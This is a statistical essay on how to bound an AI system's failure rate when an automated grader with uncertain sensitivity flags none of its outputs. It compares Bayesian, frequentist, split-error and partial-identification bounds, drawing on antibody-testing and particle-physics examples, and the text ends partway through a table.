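*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), which models the errors of automated judges, uses a Beta(1, 0.5) prior for human judges because it favours values near 1, reflecting trust in them. The human labels supply most of the information in that model, so the choice of prior does little harm. In a zero-flag calculation with no validation data, the same prior lowers the bound by only four points compared with the uniform prior, because its density at zero sensitivity is still half the uniform prior's.

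A Beta(9, 1) prior on sensitivity has a mean of 0.9 and puts 0.2% probability on values below 0.5. An evaluator who chooses this prior from belief alone, without testing the grader on any known failures, gets almost the same bound as one who collected 50 known failures. Flor and colleagues count it as an advantage of the Bayesian method that expert judgement can replace a validation study. But a reader then can't tell from the bound whether anyone measured the grader's sensitivity.

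A prior that excludes low sensitivities can exclude real graders. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) requires only that a grader accept good items more often than bad ones. The smallest model in the paper wrongly accepted 78.6% of the bad items, so its sensitivity was about 21%, and a prior that starts at 0.5 would give that value zero probability.

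### A small chance of a blind grader

If the grader catches even one failure in the validation data, the density at zero sensitivity becomes zero, because a grader with zero sensitivity could not have caught it. This applies to the run only if its failures resemble the known ones. For example, an evaluator might accept Beta(46, 6) for ordinary failures but add a 1% chance that the system fails only in ways the grader never flags, which puts 1% of the prior at zero sensitivity.

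A blind grader always produces a clean run, while a working grader, averaged over a flat prior on the failure rate, does so only 0.038% of the time. If the prior probability of blindness is 1%, a clean run raises it to 96%, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, compared with 0.114% if the grader is certain to work. A prior probability of 1 in 10,000 still gives a bound of 76%, while 1 in 100,000 gives 0.14%.

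Few evaluators would accept that conclusion, which results largely from the flat prior on the failure rate. That prior puts 99.9% of its probability on failure rates above 0.1%, even though it looks neutral. A clean run is then very unlikely unless the grader is blind, so blindness becomes the most likely explanation. If the evaluator had instead given even odds that the system fails too rarely for a failure to show up in 3,000 outputs, a clean run would be unsurprising, and the chance of blindness would rise only from 1% to 2%. But an evaluator with that prior already has most of the reassurance they hoped to get from the test.

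The automated gate that Zhang and colleagues studied caught none of 23 known defects. Updating a uniform distribution for its sensitivity with that result gives a Beta(1, 24) prior, whose density is highest at zero. If the gate then passed another 100 conversations, the Bayesian upper bound on the failure rate would be 90%, down from 95% before any data. On an earlier batch, Zhang and colleagues count the gate as having caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, with an interval of 6% to 55%, so the same gate's measured sensitivity can be low on one batch and zero on the next.

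### The Santa Clara survey again

In the Santa Clara County antibody survey, the test's sensitivity varied from one validation study to another. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the survey's data. The survey's revised report combined three studies of sensitivity, which Gelman and Vehtari (2022) list in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*. The test detected 78 of 85 known infections (92%) in one study, 27 of 37 (73%) in another and 25 of 35 (71%) in the third.

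The survey's researchers pooled the three studies, which assumes the test had the same sensitivity everywhere. Gelman and Carpenter let sensitivity differ between studies. Their model draws the logit of each study's sensitivity, log(s/(1 − s)), from a normal distribution, and draws the logit of the sensitivity in the survey from the same distribution. The width of that distribution determines how much we can learn from the three studies about sensitivity in the survey. Three studies are too few to estimate the width, so the model needs a prior on it, called a hyperprior.

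They began with a weak hyperprior, which allowed typical widths of up to about 1. For a test with a typical sensitivity of 0.8, a width of 1 means that most studies would find sensitivities between 0.60 and 0.92. With this hyperprior, the 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0 to 16%, although only 1.5% of people had tested positive. The interval for the test's sensitivity in the survey ran from 6.5% to 100%, and if the true sensitivity were near the low end, the test would miss most infections and prevalence could be very high.

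They then tried a stronger hyperprior, with a scale of 0.3 instead of 1, under which most studies would find sensitivities between 0.78 and 0.87. The upper end of the prevalence interval fell from 16% to 2.1%, while the median estimate stayed at 1.6%. The data were the same, so the hyperprior alone accounts for the drop. Specificity was less of a problem because 13 studies had measured it.

Gelman and Vehtari later added an automatic check that slightly strengthens or weakens the prior and measures how much the answer changes. For prevalence under the weak hyperprior, the check returned the warning "potential strong prior / weak likelihood". It gave no such warning for prevalence in the simpler model that pools the studies, although pooling is the stronger assumption. The check varies only the stated priors, so it can't test assumptions built into the model, such as pooling.

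### Are informative priors legitimate?

Gelman and Carpenter argue that they had real knowledge to add, because nobody believed that the test might catch only 6.5% of infections. The absurdly wide interval made them realise that their first model had left this knowledge out. They also argue that every analysis must make some assumption about the width, and that the only way to avoid the prior's influence would be to "sweep it under the rug". Pooling the studies sets the width to exactly zero, which is a more extreme assumption than either of theirs. A non-Bayesian estimating the width from three studies would also need some outside constraint.

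The main objection is that Gelman and Carpenter tightened the hyperprior after seeing an upper end of 16% and judging it too high. An analyst who does this whenever an interval looks too wide is not following a fixed procedure, so the coverage of the resulting intervals is unknown. Someone with an interest in a low number could do the same with less justification. Gelman and Carpenter partly answer this by publishing results for a range of hyperpriors, which show that the scale for sensitivity has to be 0.5 or less to rule out extremely high prevalences.

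Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, objects to priors in general, along with normal approximations, as "always suspect in small samples". He uses a form of test inversion instead, which needs no prior and gives a range of 0% to 2% for Santa Clara. But he still makes the pooling assumption, that the test has a single sensitivity across the validation samples and the survey, and this is why his upper end stays close to 2% instead of rising to 16%.

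A more general objection applies to quantities that the data cannot determine however large the sample. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of such problems, reports that standard Bayesian intervals for them are too narrow by frequentist standards. With uniform priors, for example, the upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly towards zero as n grows. This fall comes entirely from the prior, because a blind grader would explain any number of unflagged outputs equally well.

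Gelman and Carpenter's defence is sound in principle but harder to use for AI graders. They could appeal to general experience that laboratory tests do not vary much between sites, but a grader's detection rate can vary widely with the type of fault. Mohammadi's best language-model grader caught 86% of planted faults overall but only 18% of invented promises. These figures differ by 3.3 on the logit scale, where Gelman and Carpenter call a shift of 1 "a pretty big change".

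In the running example, suppose the sensitivity for this run's failures comes from a bell curve on the logit scale, centred on 0.9. With a width of 0.3, the bound stays at about 0.11%. It is 0.12% with a width of 1 and about 2% with a width of 2. An evaluator who has measured the grader on several kinds of failure has some basis for choosing a width, but if all the known failures came from a single source, there is no such basis and the data from the run won't provide one.

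A Bayesian analysis needs a full distribution for the sensitivity, and Heinrich and colleagues note that a range for such a quantity is not enough. An evaluator can often defend only a range. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, assumed only that the sensitivity of the swab tests lay between 0.7 and 0.95.

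## What can be claimed if only a range for sensitivity is credible?

Stoye's assumption that swab tests catch between 70% and 95% of infections is an example of partial identification, an approach most associated with the economist Charles Manski. The analyst makes only the assumptions they find credible, then reports every value of the unknown quantity that fits both those assumptions and the data. These values make up the identified set. Stronger assumptions shrink the set, but collecting more data stops shrinking it after a certain point.

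Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, argue against publishing a single estimate that rests on assumptions nobody can justify. Early in the pandemic, few people had been tested, and those who had were mostly ill. Manski and Molinari assumed only that infection was at least as common among people who were tested as among those who weren't, and that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. For Illinois on 6 April 2020, these assumptions put the share of people infected between 0.1% and 51.7%. Manski and Molinari did not publish a narrower range because they saw no credible basis for a stronger assumption.

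They also criticise the usual way of showing uncertainty, which is to repeat a calculation under several strong assumptions, none of them realistic. The same criticism applies to an evaluator who lists the bounds for sensitivities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, unless they can explain why the sensitivity couldn't be 0.4.

### From a range of sensitivities to a range of failure rates

If the grader has no false positives, the flag rate p equals the failure rate θ times the sensitivity s, so θ = p/s. Suppose the evaluator believes only that s lies between some floor and 1. The identified set for θ then runs from p, where the grader is perfect, to p/floor, where its sensitivity is at the floor. Every value in between is included because each corresponds to some sensitivity in the range.

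In Illinois on 16 March 2020, 9.2% of people tested were positive. With Stoye's sensitivity range of 0.7 to 0.95, between 9.7% and 13.1% of those tested were infected. The calculation doesn't require sensitivity to be the same for everyone, only that the average lies in the range.

The bound depends on which quantity is given a range. Manski and Molinari put theirs on the share of negative results that are wrong, and Stoye points out that this determines much of the answer in advance. If between 10% and 40% of negatives are wrong, then between 10% and 40% of the people tested are infected even if nobody tests positive. For the Illinois data of 16 March, Manski and Molinari's assumption gives an upper limit of 46% on the infection rate, while Stoye's gives 13%.

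An evaluator might make the same mistake with a grader by assuming that no more than 1% of unflagged outputs are failures. Any run without flags would then give an upper bound of 1%, whether it had ten outputs or ten million, because the bound comes entirely from the assumption. A minimum sensitivity does not restrict the failure rate by itself, so the bound still depends on how many outputs were graded.

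### Why the range closes when there are no flags

If the true flag rate is exactly zero and the floor on sensitivity is above zero, the identified set for the failure rate runs from 0 to 0/floor, so it contains only zero. For example, if a grader catches at least 5% of failures and would never flag anything, however many outputs it graded, then the system never fails. With unlimited data, not knowing the exact sensitivity therefore adds no uncertainty about the failure rate in this case.

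In a real run the evaluator knows only that the grader flagged none of the n outputs, so the flag rate could be as high as about 3/n. Dividing by the floor, the lowest credible sensitivity, gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(n × floor). The bound is above zero only because the number of outputs is limited, and dividing by the floor makes it larger. The table compares this with a system whose flag rate is 1%.

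| Sensitivity floor | Bound, 3,000 outputs, no flags | Bound, 30,000 outputs, no flags | Identified set if the flag rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20% | 0.020% | 1% to 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.50% | 0.050% | 1% to 5% |
| 0.05 | 2.0% | 0.20% | 1% to 20% |

The bounds for 3,000 outputs match the earlier table for known sensitivities, but here the evaluator needs only to believe that the grader's sensitivity is at least the floor. Ten times as many unflagged outputs would lower each of these bounds tenfold, but the bounds in the last column fall much less with more outputs. With a floor of 0.5, 30 flags in 3,000 outputs give a 95% upper bound of 2.7%, and 3,000 flags in 300,000 give 2.1%. At this 1% flag rate, more outputs cannot bring the bound below 2%, because the grader may be missing half of the failures.

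A run may also have no flags only because it is too short. If the true flag rate is 0.03%, a run of 3,000 outputs has no flags 41% of the time. A run of three million would produce about 900 flags, and if sensitivity is at least 0.5, the evaluator could only place the failure rate between 0.03% and 0.06%. Longer runs therefore keep lowering the bound only as long as no flags appear.

### What the 95% covers

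For a partly identified quantity, an analyst can build an interval that contains the whole identified set 95% of the time, or one that contains only the true value 95% of the time. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, show that covering only the true value allows a shorter interval. When the set is wide, the true value can be close to only one of its ends, so sampling error at the other end is very unlikely to make the interval miss it. The analyst can therefore allow a 5% chance of error at each end instead of 2.5%.

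The simple version of this rule fails when the set is very narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends and coverage can fall towards 90%. Imbens and Manski correct for this with a slightly wider interval. Stoye (2007) argues in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that their final result also relied on an unnoticed assumption about how precisely the analyst can estimate a nuisance parameter.

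An evaluator with no flags can avoid these complications because they want only an upper bound, which already gets the full 5% error allowance. If the true failure rate is above the range bound and the true sensitivity is at or above the floor, then θs is above 0.0998%, and the probability of no flags in a run of 3,000 is below 5%. This holds for every sensitivity in the range, so the evaluator does not need to know the true value.

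### The worst prior on the range

A Bayesian evaluator who believes only a range for sensitivity has no single prior to use, but can use the prior within that range that gives the highest bound on the failure rate. That prior puts all its weight on the lowest sensitivity in the range. For a known sensitivity s and a flat prior on the failure rate, the posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds t is very nearly (1 − ts)^(n + 1), which falls as s rises. For any prior spread over the range, the posterior probability is a weighted average of these values, so it can't exceed the value at the lowest sensitivity.

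The worst prior therefore puts all its weight on the floor, and its Bayesian bound equals the range bound, which is 0.20% for a floor of 0.5. A uniform prior from 0.5 to 1 gave 0.147%, about a quarter lower. That reduction depends on the added belief that sensitivities near 0.5 are no more likely than those near 1, which a range alone doesn't justify.

The two bounds agree only if the evaluator's beliefs about the grader's sensitivity don't depend on the failure rate. If the evaluator allows that a system that fails often might also fail in ways that are harder to catch, the worst case is a grader with the lowest credible sensitivity at high failure rates and perfect sensitivity at low ones. The Bayesian bound then rises from 0.20% to 0.24%. The guaranteed bound stays at 0.20% because it comes from testing each failure rate separately.

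Engineers who assess safety-critical software have for some time used worst-case priors, under the name conservative Bayesian inference. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, where experts could not agree that the protection system's software was as reliable as the original safety requirement demanded. Experts find it hard to give a full probability distribution for a failure rate, but they may be able to say, for example, that they are 99% confident it is below 0.05%.

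Bishop and colleagues use the most pessimistic distribution consistent with an expert's 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.05%. Before any testing, this distribution puts 99% of the probability at exactly 0.05% and 1% at certain failure, so the chance of failure on the next use could be as high as 1.05%. Each successful test makes very high failure rates less believable. The worst case falls to 0.057% after 50 tests without failure and to 0.0504% after 1,000. It never falls below 0.05%, because the expert did not say how the 99% is spread below that value, and the pessimistic distribution puts all of it at 0.05%.

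The range bound keeps falling as unflagged outputs accumulate because it assumes the worst case only for the grader. If the evaluator also took the worst case over all priors on the failure rate, no run could lower the bound, since one possible prior is certainty that the rate is 10%, and no number of unflagged outputs would change that. Bishop and colleagues are instead pessimistic about the failure rate and assume a perfect "oracle", meaning that testers notice every failure. By their calculation, 4,602 tests without failure give 99% confidence in a failure rate below 0.1%. If the testers might miss half of the failures, the same tests support a bound of only 0.2%.

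Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to experts who give probabilities for several ranges at once. The worst priors are again concentrated on a few points, many of them at the ends of the ranges. Nobody holds such beliefs, and Salako and Muhammad describe the priors as cautious readings of the evidence. They stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The lowest credible sensitivity is the worst case for someone trying to show that a system rarely fails, while a perfect grader is the worst case for someone trying to show from a handful of flags that it fails often.

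### How poor would the grader have to be?

An evaluator who can't defend any particular floor can turn the calculation around. They choose the claim they want to make about the failure rate, and then work out how low the sensitivity could be before the run stops supporting it. For a claim that θ is below T, this break-even sensitivity is

s = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / T, or about 3/(nT).

With 3,000 unflagged outputs, claiming a failure rate below 0.2% requires a sensitivity above 0.5. Claiming a rate below 1% requires a sensitivity above only 0.1, while claiming a rate below 0.1% requires one above 0.998, which no grader in the published tests could be shown to have. Doubling the number of unflagged outputs halves the sensitivity required for any claim.

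We then only need to know whether the grader's sensitivity could be lower than assumed, which is often much easier than estimating the sensitivity itself. If the grader caught only half of failures like the 50 known ones, it would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of catching 45 or more of those 50. So the validation set all but rules out a sensitivity of 0.5 for failures of that kind. The 0.2% claim can fail only if the system's failures are much harder to catch than the known ones.

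WildGuard caught 23% of the unsafe answers in Yang and colleagues' test. If that figure carried over to this run, the 1% claim would stand but the 0.2% claim would not. The language-model grader in *Claw-Eval* caught 56% of violations, which is above the break-even value for the 0.2% claim. However, the exact lower limit for that grader is 35%, well below break-even, so the 0.2% claim would remain in doubt.

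### Where does the floor come from?

Critics can fairly object to a sensitivity floor of 0.5 if the evaluator has assumed it without measuring anything. An evaluator who wants to report an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate could simply assume the floor that produces it. Stoye's lower limit of 0.7 was easier to defend because it came from the medical literature on swab tests, and Cornell University had used the same range to plan its reopening in autumn 2020. Published sensitivities of AI graders range from 23% to 99%, so there is no consensus to support a floor.

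A sensitivity floor is an assumption, but the other methods also require assumptions, if only that the run's failures resemble the known ones. A floor puts everything the evaluator takes on trust into one number, which a reader can replace. A reader who prefers a floor of 0.25 to one of 0.5 doubles the bound. This makes the bound more transparent, but it is still exactly as credible as its floor. Choosing the floor before the run, and reporting the break-even sensitivity with the bound, at least prevents the evaluator from picking a floor to get the bound they want.

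Measurements can also support a floor for the sensitivity without determining its exact value. Suppose the evaluator knows the kinds of failure a system might produce but not how common each one is. The average sensitivity can't be lower than the sensitivity for the hardest kind, which can therefore serve as the floor. Mohammadi's best grader did worst on invented promises, catching 9 of 50, which gives an exact lower limit of 0.086 on its sensitivity to them. If 2.5% of the error allowance goes to this limit and 2.5% to the flag rate, the bound on the failure rate for 3,000 unflagged outputs is 1.4%. That is about nine times the 0.157% from the running example's validation set, but it holds for any mix of the six kinds of fault that Mohammadi planted.

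The evaluator can test many kinds of failure this way without dividing the error allowance among them. The floor is the lowest of the lower limits, so it can be too high only if the limit for the truly hardest kind is too high, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. The bound still depends on the list of kinds being complete and the 50 examples of each being independent. Independence is doubtful here, because Mohammadi's 50 invented promises used only four sentences.

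Ranges also help when the evaluator doubts the human labels. Obradović assumes that the laboratory test's accuracy lies within a stated set, and reports all the accuracy values for the rapid test that are consistent with that assumption. In an independent study of the same rapid test, the share of infections it missed among people without symptoms could have been up to 4.6 times the widely quoted figure from its developer's interim results.

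Suppose the evaluator can say only that the reviewers who collected the known failures recognise at least 80% of real ones. The lower limit on the grader's sensitivity is then 0.8 times the measured lower limit of 0.782, or 0.626. Dividing the flag-rate limit of 0.123% by 0.626 gives an upper bound of 0.196% on the failure rate. This bound combines a measured limit with an asserted range. Sampling error in the validation set and the run accounts for 0.157%, and doubt about the reviewers adds the remaining 0.039 percentage points.

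### Failures that the grader never catches

A floor above zero rules out the most awkward possibility, that some failures are invisible to the grader. A grader that reads only a system's final reply can't see that the system issued an unauthorised refund along the way. To see what a clean run shows in such a case, it helps to split the failure rate in two:

θ = θ_c + θ_u,

where θ_c is the rate of failures that the grader has some chance of catching and θ_u is the rate of failures that it never flags. If the grader catches a share s_c of the catchable failures, the probability of no flags is

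(1 − θ_c s_c)^n.

The probability of a clean run does not depend on the uncatchable rate θ_u. With s_c = 0.9, the 3,000 outputs limit θ_c to 0.111% but place no limit on θ_u. A system that fails in half of its outputs, always in ways the grader cannot catch, is as likely to produce a clean run as one that never fails. Adding outputs lowers the limit on θ_c but not on θ_u, so the upper bound on the total failure rate stays at 100%.

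Manski and Molinari had the same difficulty with untested people. Only 0.5% of the population of Illinois had been tested by 6 April 2020. With no assumption about the other 99.5%, the range for the infection rate would have been at least 99.5 percentage points wide, even with a perfect test. They roughly halved the range by assuming that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested ones, which was reasonable because doctors mostly tested people with symptoms.

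A similar assumption for graders, that uncatchable failures are no more common than catchable ones, is hard to defend. Doctors aimed their tests at the people most likely to be infected, whereas developers have often trained away the failures that graders can catch, so the remaining ones are more likely to be uncatchable. If the assumption held, the total failure rate would be at most twice θ_c, and the bound for the running example would be 0.22%.

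A weaker version of the assumption may be easier to accept. If a share h of a system's failures is uncatchable and the grader catches 90% of the rest, the overall sensitivity is 0.9 × (1 − h). A minimum sensitivity therefore limits the uncatchable share, and the break-even sensitivity shows how high that limit can be. The table gives the break-even sensitivity for 3,000 unflagged outputs.

| Claim about the failure rate | Break-even sensitivity | Largest invisible share the claim can survive |
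|---|---|---|
| below 0.12% | 0.83 | 8% |
| below 0.15% | 0.67 | 26% |
| below 0.2% | 0.50 | 45% |
| below 0.5% | 0.20 | 78% |
| below 1% | 0.10 | 89% |
| below 5% | 0.02 | 98% |

The last column treats the 90% as exact. To allow for the size of the validation set, the evaluator can use the lower limit of 0.742 instead, leaving an error allowance of 4.5% for the flag rate. The 0.2% claim then holds for an invisible share of up to 30%, down from 45%, and the 1% claim for a share of up to 86%.

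Weak claims are therefore fairly robust. The claim that the failure rate is below 1% can hold even if the grader misses nearly nine-tenths of the system's failures. But we cannot tell from the run what share of failures the grader misses, and that share is not itself a failure rate. The only direct evidence about θ_u comes from a source other than the grader, such as people reading a random sample of the unflagged outputs.

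### Ranges inside an estimate

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses ranges differently, to constrain an estimate of a system's failure rate. The estimate comes from a small set of outputs labelled by both people and a grader, and a much larger set labelled by the grader alone. The paper uses maximum likelihood, which picks the failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that make all the labels most probable. With few human labels, this can settle on implausible values for the grader, so the paper restricts the sensitivity and the false-positive rate each to the central 75% of a Bayesian distribution based on the human labels. If the grader caught 45 of 50 failures, the range for the sensitivity would be about 0.83 to 0.93.

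On one data set of toxic comments and one of unsafe answers, the ranges lowered the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth) by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that don't divide up the outputs. Dividing the outputs into groups by the grader's confidence, with separate ranges for each group, lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest competing method. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

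A lower mean squared error is useful to someone who wants the best single estimate, but it gives no assurance that the true rate is below any particular number. Squared error penalises an estimate equally for being too low or too high by the same amount. When failures are rare, an estimate of zero is never far from the truth, so a method that always answered zero would score well. At the lowest failure rate that Shen and colleagues simulated, 1%, with a very accurate grader and 25 human labels, their method's mean squared error was 0.0148, while always answering zero would have scored 0.0001. Their average estimate was only 2%, so a few wildly wrong estimates must account for most of the error.

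With no flags, the method estimates a failure rate of zero. The probability of a clean run, (1 − θs)^n, is highest at a failure rate of θ = 0 for every sensitivity s, so the range doesn't affect the estimate. A central 75% range leaves a one-in-eight chance that the sensitivity is below the range's lower end, 0.83. That chance is far too high for a bound that should be wrong at most 5% of the time, so the 0.12% bound an evaluator would get by using 0.83 as a floor isn't justified.

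Shen and colleagues also work out the effect of wrong assumptions about the grader's error rates in the simplest case, where the analyst fixes the sensitivity and false-positive rate at single values. As the data grow, the estimate becomes more precise but converges on the wrong value. They find that when failures are rare, a mistake in the false-positive rate distorts the estimate far more than an equal mistake in the sensitivity, because most outputs are fine and the grader has many more chances to flag one wrongly. For a zero-flag bound, sensitivity matters more, because an evaluator can safely ignore false positives, whereas overstating the sensitivity lowers the bound in direct proportion.

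The usual 95% likelihood interval, computed from the same likelihood, gives too low an upper limit when the grader flags nothing. It includes every failure rate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. With a sensitivity floor of 0.5 and no flags in 3,000 outputs, its upper limit is 0.128%, compared with 0.20% for the range bound. If the true failure rate were 0.128% and the grader's sensitivity were 0.5, 15% of runs would produce no flags, three times what a 95% bound allows. The interval relies on a normal approximation that does not hold when the estimate is zero.

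## Why do the methods give different bounds for the same data?

For the same 3,000 unflagged outputs, one method can give a bound of 0.1% and another a bound of 100%. The table compares six methods when the grader caught 45 of 50 known failures, when it caught 9 of 10, and when nobody has tested it on known failures. The naive bound treats the grader as perfect. The split-error bound divides the allowed error evenly, the Bayesian bound uses uniform priors on the failure rate and the sensitivity, and the range bound assumes only that the sensitivity is at least 0.5. All six assume that the grader never flags a good output.

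| Method | 45 of 50 caught | 9 of 10 caught | No validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| Test inversion | 0.104% | 0.102% | 100% (vacuous) |
| Plug-in | 0.111% | 0.111% | no answer |
| Bayesian | 0.114% | 0.126% | 65% |
| Split-error | 0.157% | 0.22% | 100% (vacuous) |
| Range, floor 0.5 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

Without validation data, the plug-in method has no estimate of the grader's detection rate to divide by. The split-error and test-inversion bounds rise to 100% because the grader might catch nothing, and the Bayesian 65% depends heavily on the uniform priors. Only the naive and range methods still give a useful number, because they never use validation data and rely instead on an assumption about the grader.

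Uncertainty about the grader's sensitivity causes almost all of the differences between the bounds. If the evaluator knew the sensitivity was exactly 0.9, the standard frequentist bound and the Bayesian bound would both be 0.111%. Heinrich and colleagues note the same agreement in physics, for a detector with a known efficiency and no background events.

### Average over poor graders, or guard against the worst one?

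After 45 catches out of 50, the grader's true sensitivity could be as low as 0.78. The Bayesian evaluator gives such low values little weight, while the split-error evaluator uses the lowest sensitivity and the highest flag rate that the two limits allow. The split-error bound is therefore 0.157%, which is 38% higher than the Bayesian bound. After 9 catches out of 10, the split-error bound is 76% higher than the Bayesian one.

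The best argument for averaging is that two unlucky results rarely occur together. With uniform priors, the failure rate has only a 1.6% chance of exceeding 0.157%, so the split-error evaluator accepts a looser bound in return for much more than 95% assurance.

Averaging also makes sense to a frequentist if sensitivity varies from one test to the next. Under the usual definition of coverage, given in *On Bayesian Treatment of Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Calculation*, a method must reach its stated success rate whatever the true value is. *Coverage Of Confidence Intervals For Poisson Statistics In Presence Of Systematic Uncertainties* suggests relaxing this definition so that the repeated experiments need only be similar, not identical. Someone who tests hundreds of systems with many different graders may be satisfied if 5% of all the bounds are wrong. Heinrich and colleagues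 describe a related argument, that a method falls short of its stated success rate in different places in different experiments, so the shortfalls average out, but they add that most frequentists in particle physics don't accept it.

The argument for guarding against the worst case is that each grader has only one sensitivity. If that sensitivity is low, every bound from the grader is more likely to be wrong, and good graders elsewhere don't help the people who rely on this one. Linnemann states the requirement that a limit must be valid for any sensitivity, "no matter how improbable".

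In practice, these methods don't guard against every possibility. DiCiccio and colleagues found that the cutoff for their test statistic was about four times as large if 5% of antibody tests came back positive as at the best-fitting rate. Allowing for every possible rate would have made their intervals extremely wide, so they searched only a region that the data made plausible. The split-error evaluator also stops at a lower limit. Both approaches discount very poor graders, but they differ in how much weight they give moderately poor ones.

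### Is the 95% about the procedure or about this system?

Test inversion can give a smaller upper bound than the plug-in method because its 95% confidence level applies to repeated use of the whole procedure, with a new validation set each time.

With uniform priors, the probability that this particular system's failure rate exceeds the test-inversion bound is 6.4% if the grader made 45 catches out of 50, 8.7% if it made 9 out of 10, and 13% if it made 3 out of 3. The bound has the same guarantee in all three cases, but the system's failure rate is more likely to exceed it when the evaluator has less data on the grader.

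Physicists have argued about the same effect. In *Frequentist and Bayesian confidence intervals*, Zech considers an experiment that sees no events and knows the intensity of its particle beam only to within 5%. He rejects an earlier claim that this uncertainty improves the frequentist limit, calling it inconsistent because a more precise measurement should give a tighter limit. His own conservative construction, which is similar to the split-error method, gives a considerably higher limit than he would get if the beam intensity were known exactly. The limit also depends on how he divides the error. Allowing three standard deviations for the beam instead of two tightens it, just as an uneven split does for the grader.

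Hill's *Comment on “Including Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Construction for Poisson Statistics”* examines a method that averages over the detector's efficiency but treats the signal in a frequentist way. With two events observed and six expected from background, the method's 90% limit fell from 1.56 to 1.45 as the uncertainty in the efficiency rose from 0 to 40%. When Hill changed the rule that ranks possible results, the limit rose to 1.61. The test-inversion bound for the grader also depended on the choice of ranking, varying between 0.104% and 0.112%.

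Part of test inversion's advantage comes from chance. If the evaluator already knew that the sensitivity was 0.9, the number of catches would carry no information about the failure rate, but using it to rank results would still reduce the bound after 45 catches from 0.111% to 0.093%. This is possible because the usual bound leaves some of the allowed error unused. Every run gives a bound of at least 0.111%, so the bound is never too low for a system that fails less often than that. Zech notes that, for a similar reason, published searches for exotic particles are right much more often than their stated confidence implies. An evaluator could use up the spare error equally well by tossing a coin, and Zech objects to statistical procedures that do so.

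False flags widen the gap between the two meanings of 95%. Zech illustrates this with a man who wants to know how many apples fall each night in his garden, where pears fall too. One morning he sees no fruit and concludes, with 90% confidence, that fewer than 2.3 apples fall per night on average. His wife, a classical statistician, tells him to subtract the number of pears he should have expected, so if he expected two, the limit drops to 0.3. Once it is light enough to tell apples from pears, there is nothing to subtract and the limit returns to 2.3, although he saw no fruit either time.

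For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the guaranteed bound was 0.055% and the Bayesian bound was 0.111%. With a uniform prior, there is a 22% chance that the failure rate exceeds the guaranteed bound. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) reports the same problem in counting experiments, where a frequentist bound can deserve much less belief than its stated confidence suggests if the experiment records fewer events than expected. Bayesian 90% bounds did reasonably well by the frequentist standard, with coverage of at least 86%.

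According to Zech, the physicists Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins replied that such complaints rest on "a misplaced Bayesian interpretation of classical intervals". A frequentist bound isn't meant to measure belief about one experiment. This is a strong defence for a regulator who sets one rule for many developers. The regulator doesn't need a prior to limit how often the rule approves a bad system, and developers can't lower their bounds by choosing a favourable one.

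The coverage guarantee is less useful to a company deciding whether to release one system, because the company has already seen this run and this validation result and needs to know what they imply. The Bayesian answer addresses that question directly, but it is only as good as the priors' description of what the company knows. Heinrich and colleagues note that, except in a few special cases, no method can keep both its coverage and its Bayesian credibility constant, whatever prior the analyst chooses. Anyone who wants both has to accept a bound that is too cautious by at least one standard.

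The two approaches can still give similar results. In Flor and colleagues' simulations, Lang and Reiczigel's frequentist interval, which borrows uniform priors for the sensitivity and specificity, performed almost as well as the Bayesian one and was only slightly wider. But few of those simulations covered rare failures, where the choice of method matters most.

### How often would a bad system pass?

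The bounds can be compared by false assurance, the chance that a system passes even though it fails more often than the reported bound. Feng and colleagues treat the same mistake, certifying an unreliable model, as the error their test has to control. Suppose the evaluator uses a grader only if it catches at least 45 of 50 known failures, and passes a system only if the grader then flags none of its 3,000 outputs. If the system has failure rate θ and the grader has sensitivity s, the chance of passing is

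(1 − θs)^3000 × P(at least 45 catches out of 50, given s).

If a system fails 0.2% of the time and the grader's sensitivity is 0.9, the grader flags 5.4 outputs on average and none in 0.45% of runs. It catches at least 45 known failures 62% of the time, so the system passes 0.28% of the time. If the sensitivity is only 0.5, the grader flags nothing in 5.0% of runs, but it has about a two-in-a-billion chance of catching that many known failures, so the evaluator would almost never use it.

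A small validation set is worse than a large one at screening out poor graders. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.5 catches at least 9 of 10 known failures 1.1% of the time, so the system still passes only about 0.05% of the time.

The calculation can be repeated for each method, using a system that fails slightly more often than that method's bound. With a sensitivity of 0.9, false assurance ranges from 0.3% for the range bound to 4.2% for the naive bound. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it is below one in a billion for all six methods. Even for the naive bound, false assurance peaks at only 5.6%, at a sensitivity of about 0.95, because the validation step removes most poor graders.

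By this test, the naive bound looks nearly acceptable and the more cautious bounds seem higher than necessary. That conclusion holds only if the evaluator validates the grader afresh each time and the grader catches real failures as often as known ones. For a grader reused after validation, only the chance of a clean run matters.

### When the known failures are easier to catch than the real ones

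If the grader catches 90% of the known failures but a smaller share of the failures this system produces, the chance of passing validation stays at 62%, while the chance of a clean run rises. The table gives the false assurance for a system that fails slightly more often than each bound.

| Method | Bound | Catches 90% of real failures | Catches 50% | Catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.100% | 4.2% | 14% | 34% |
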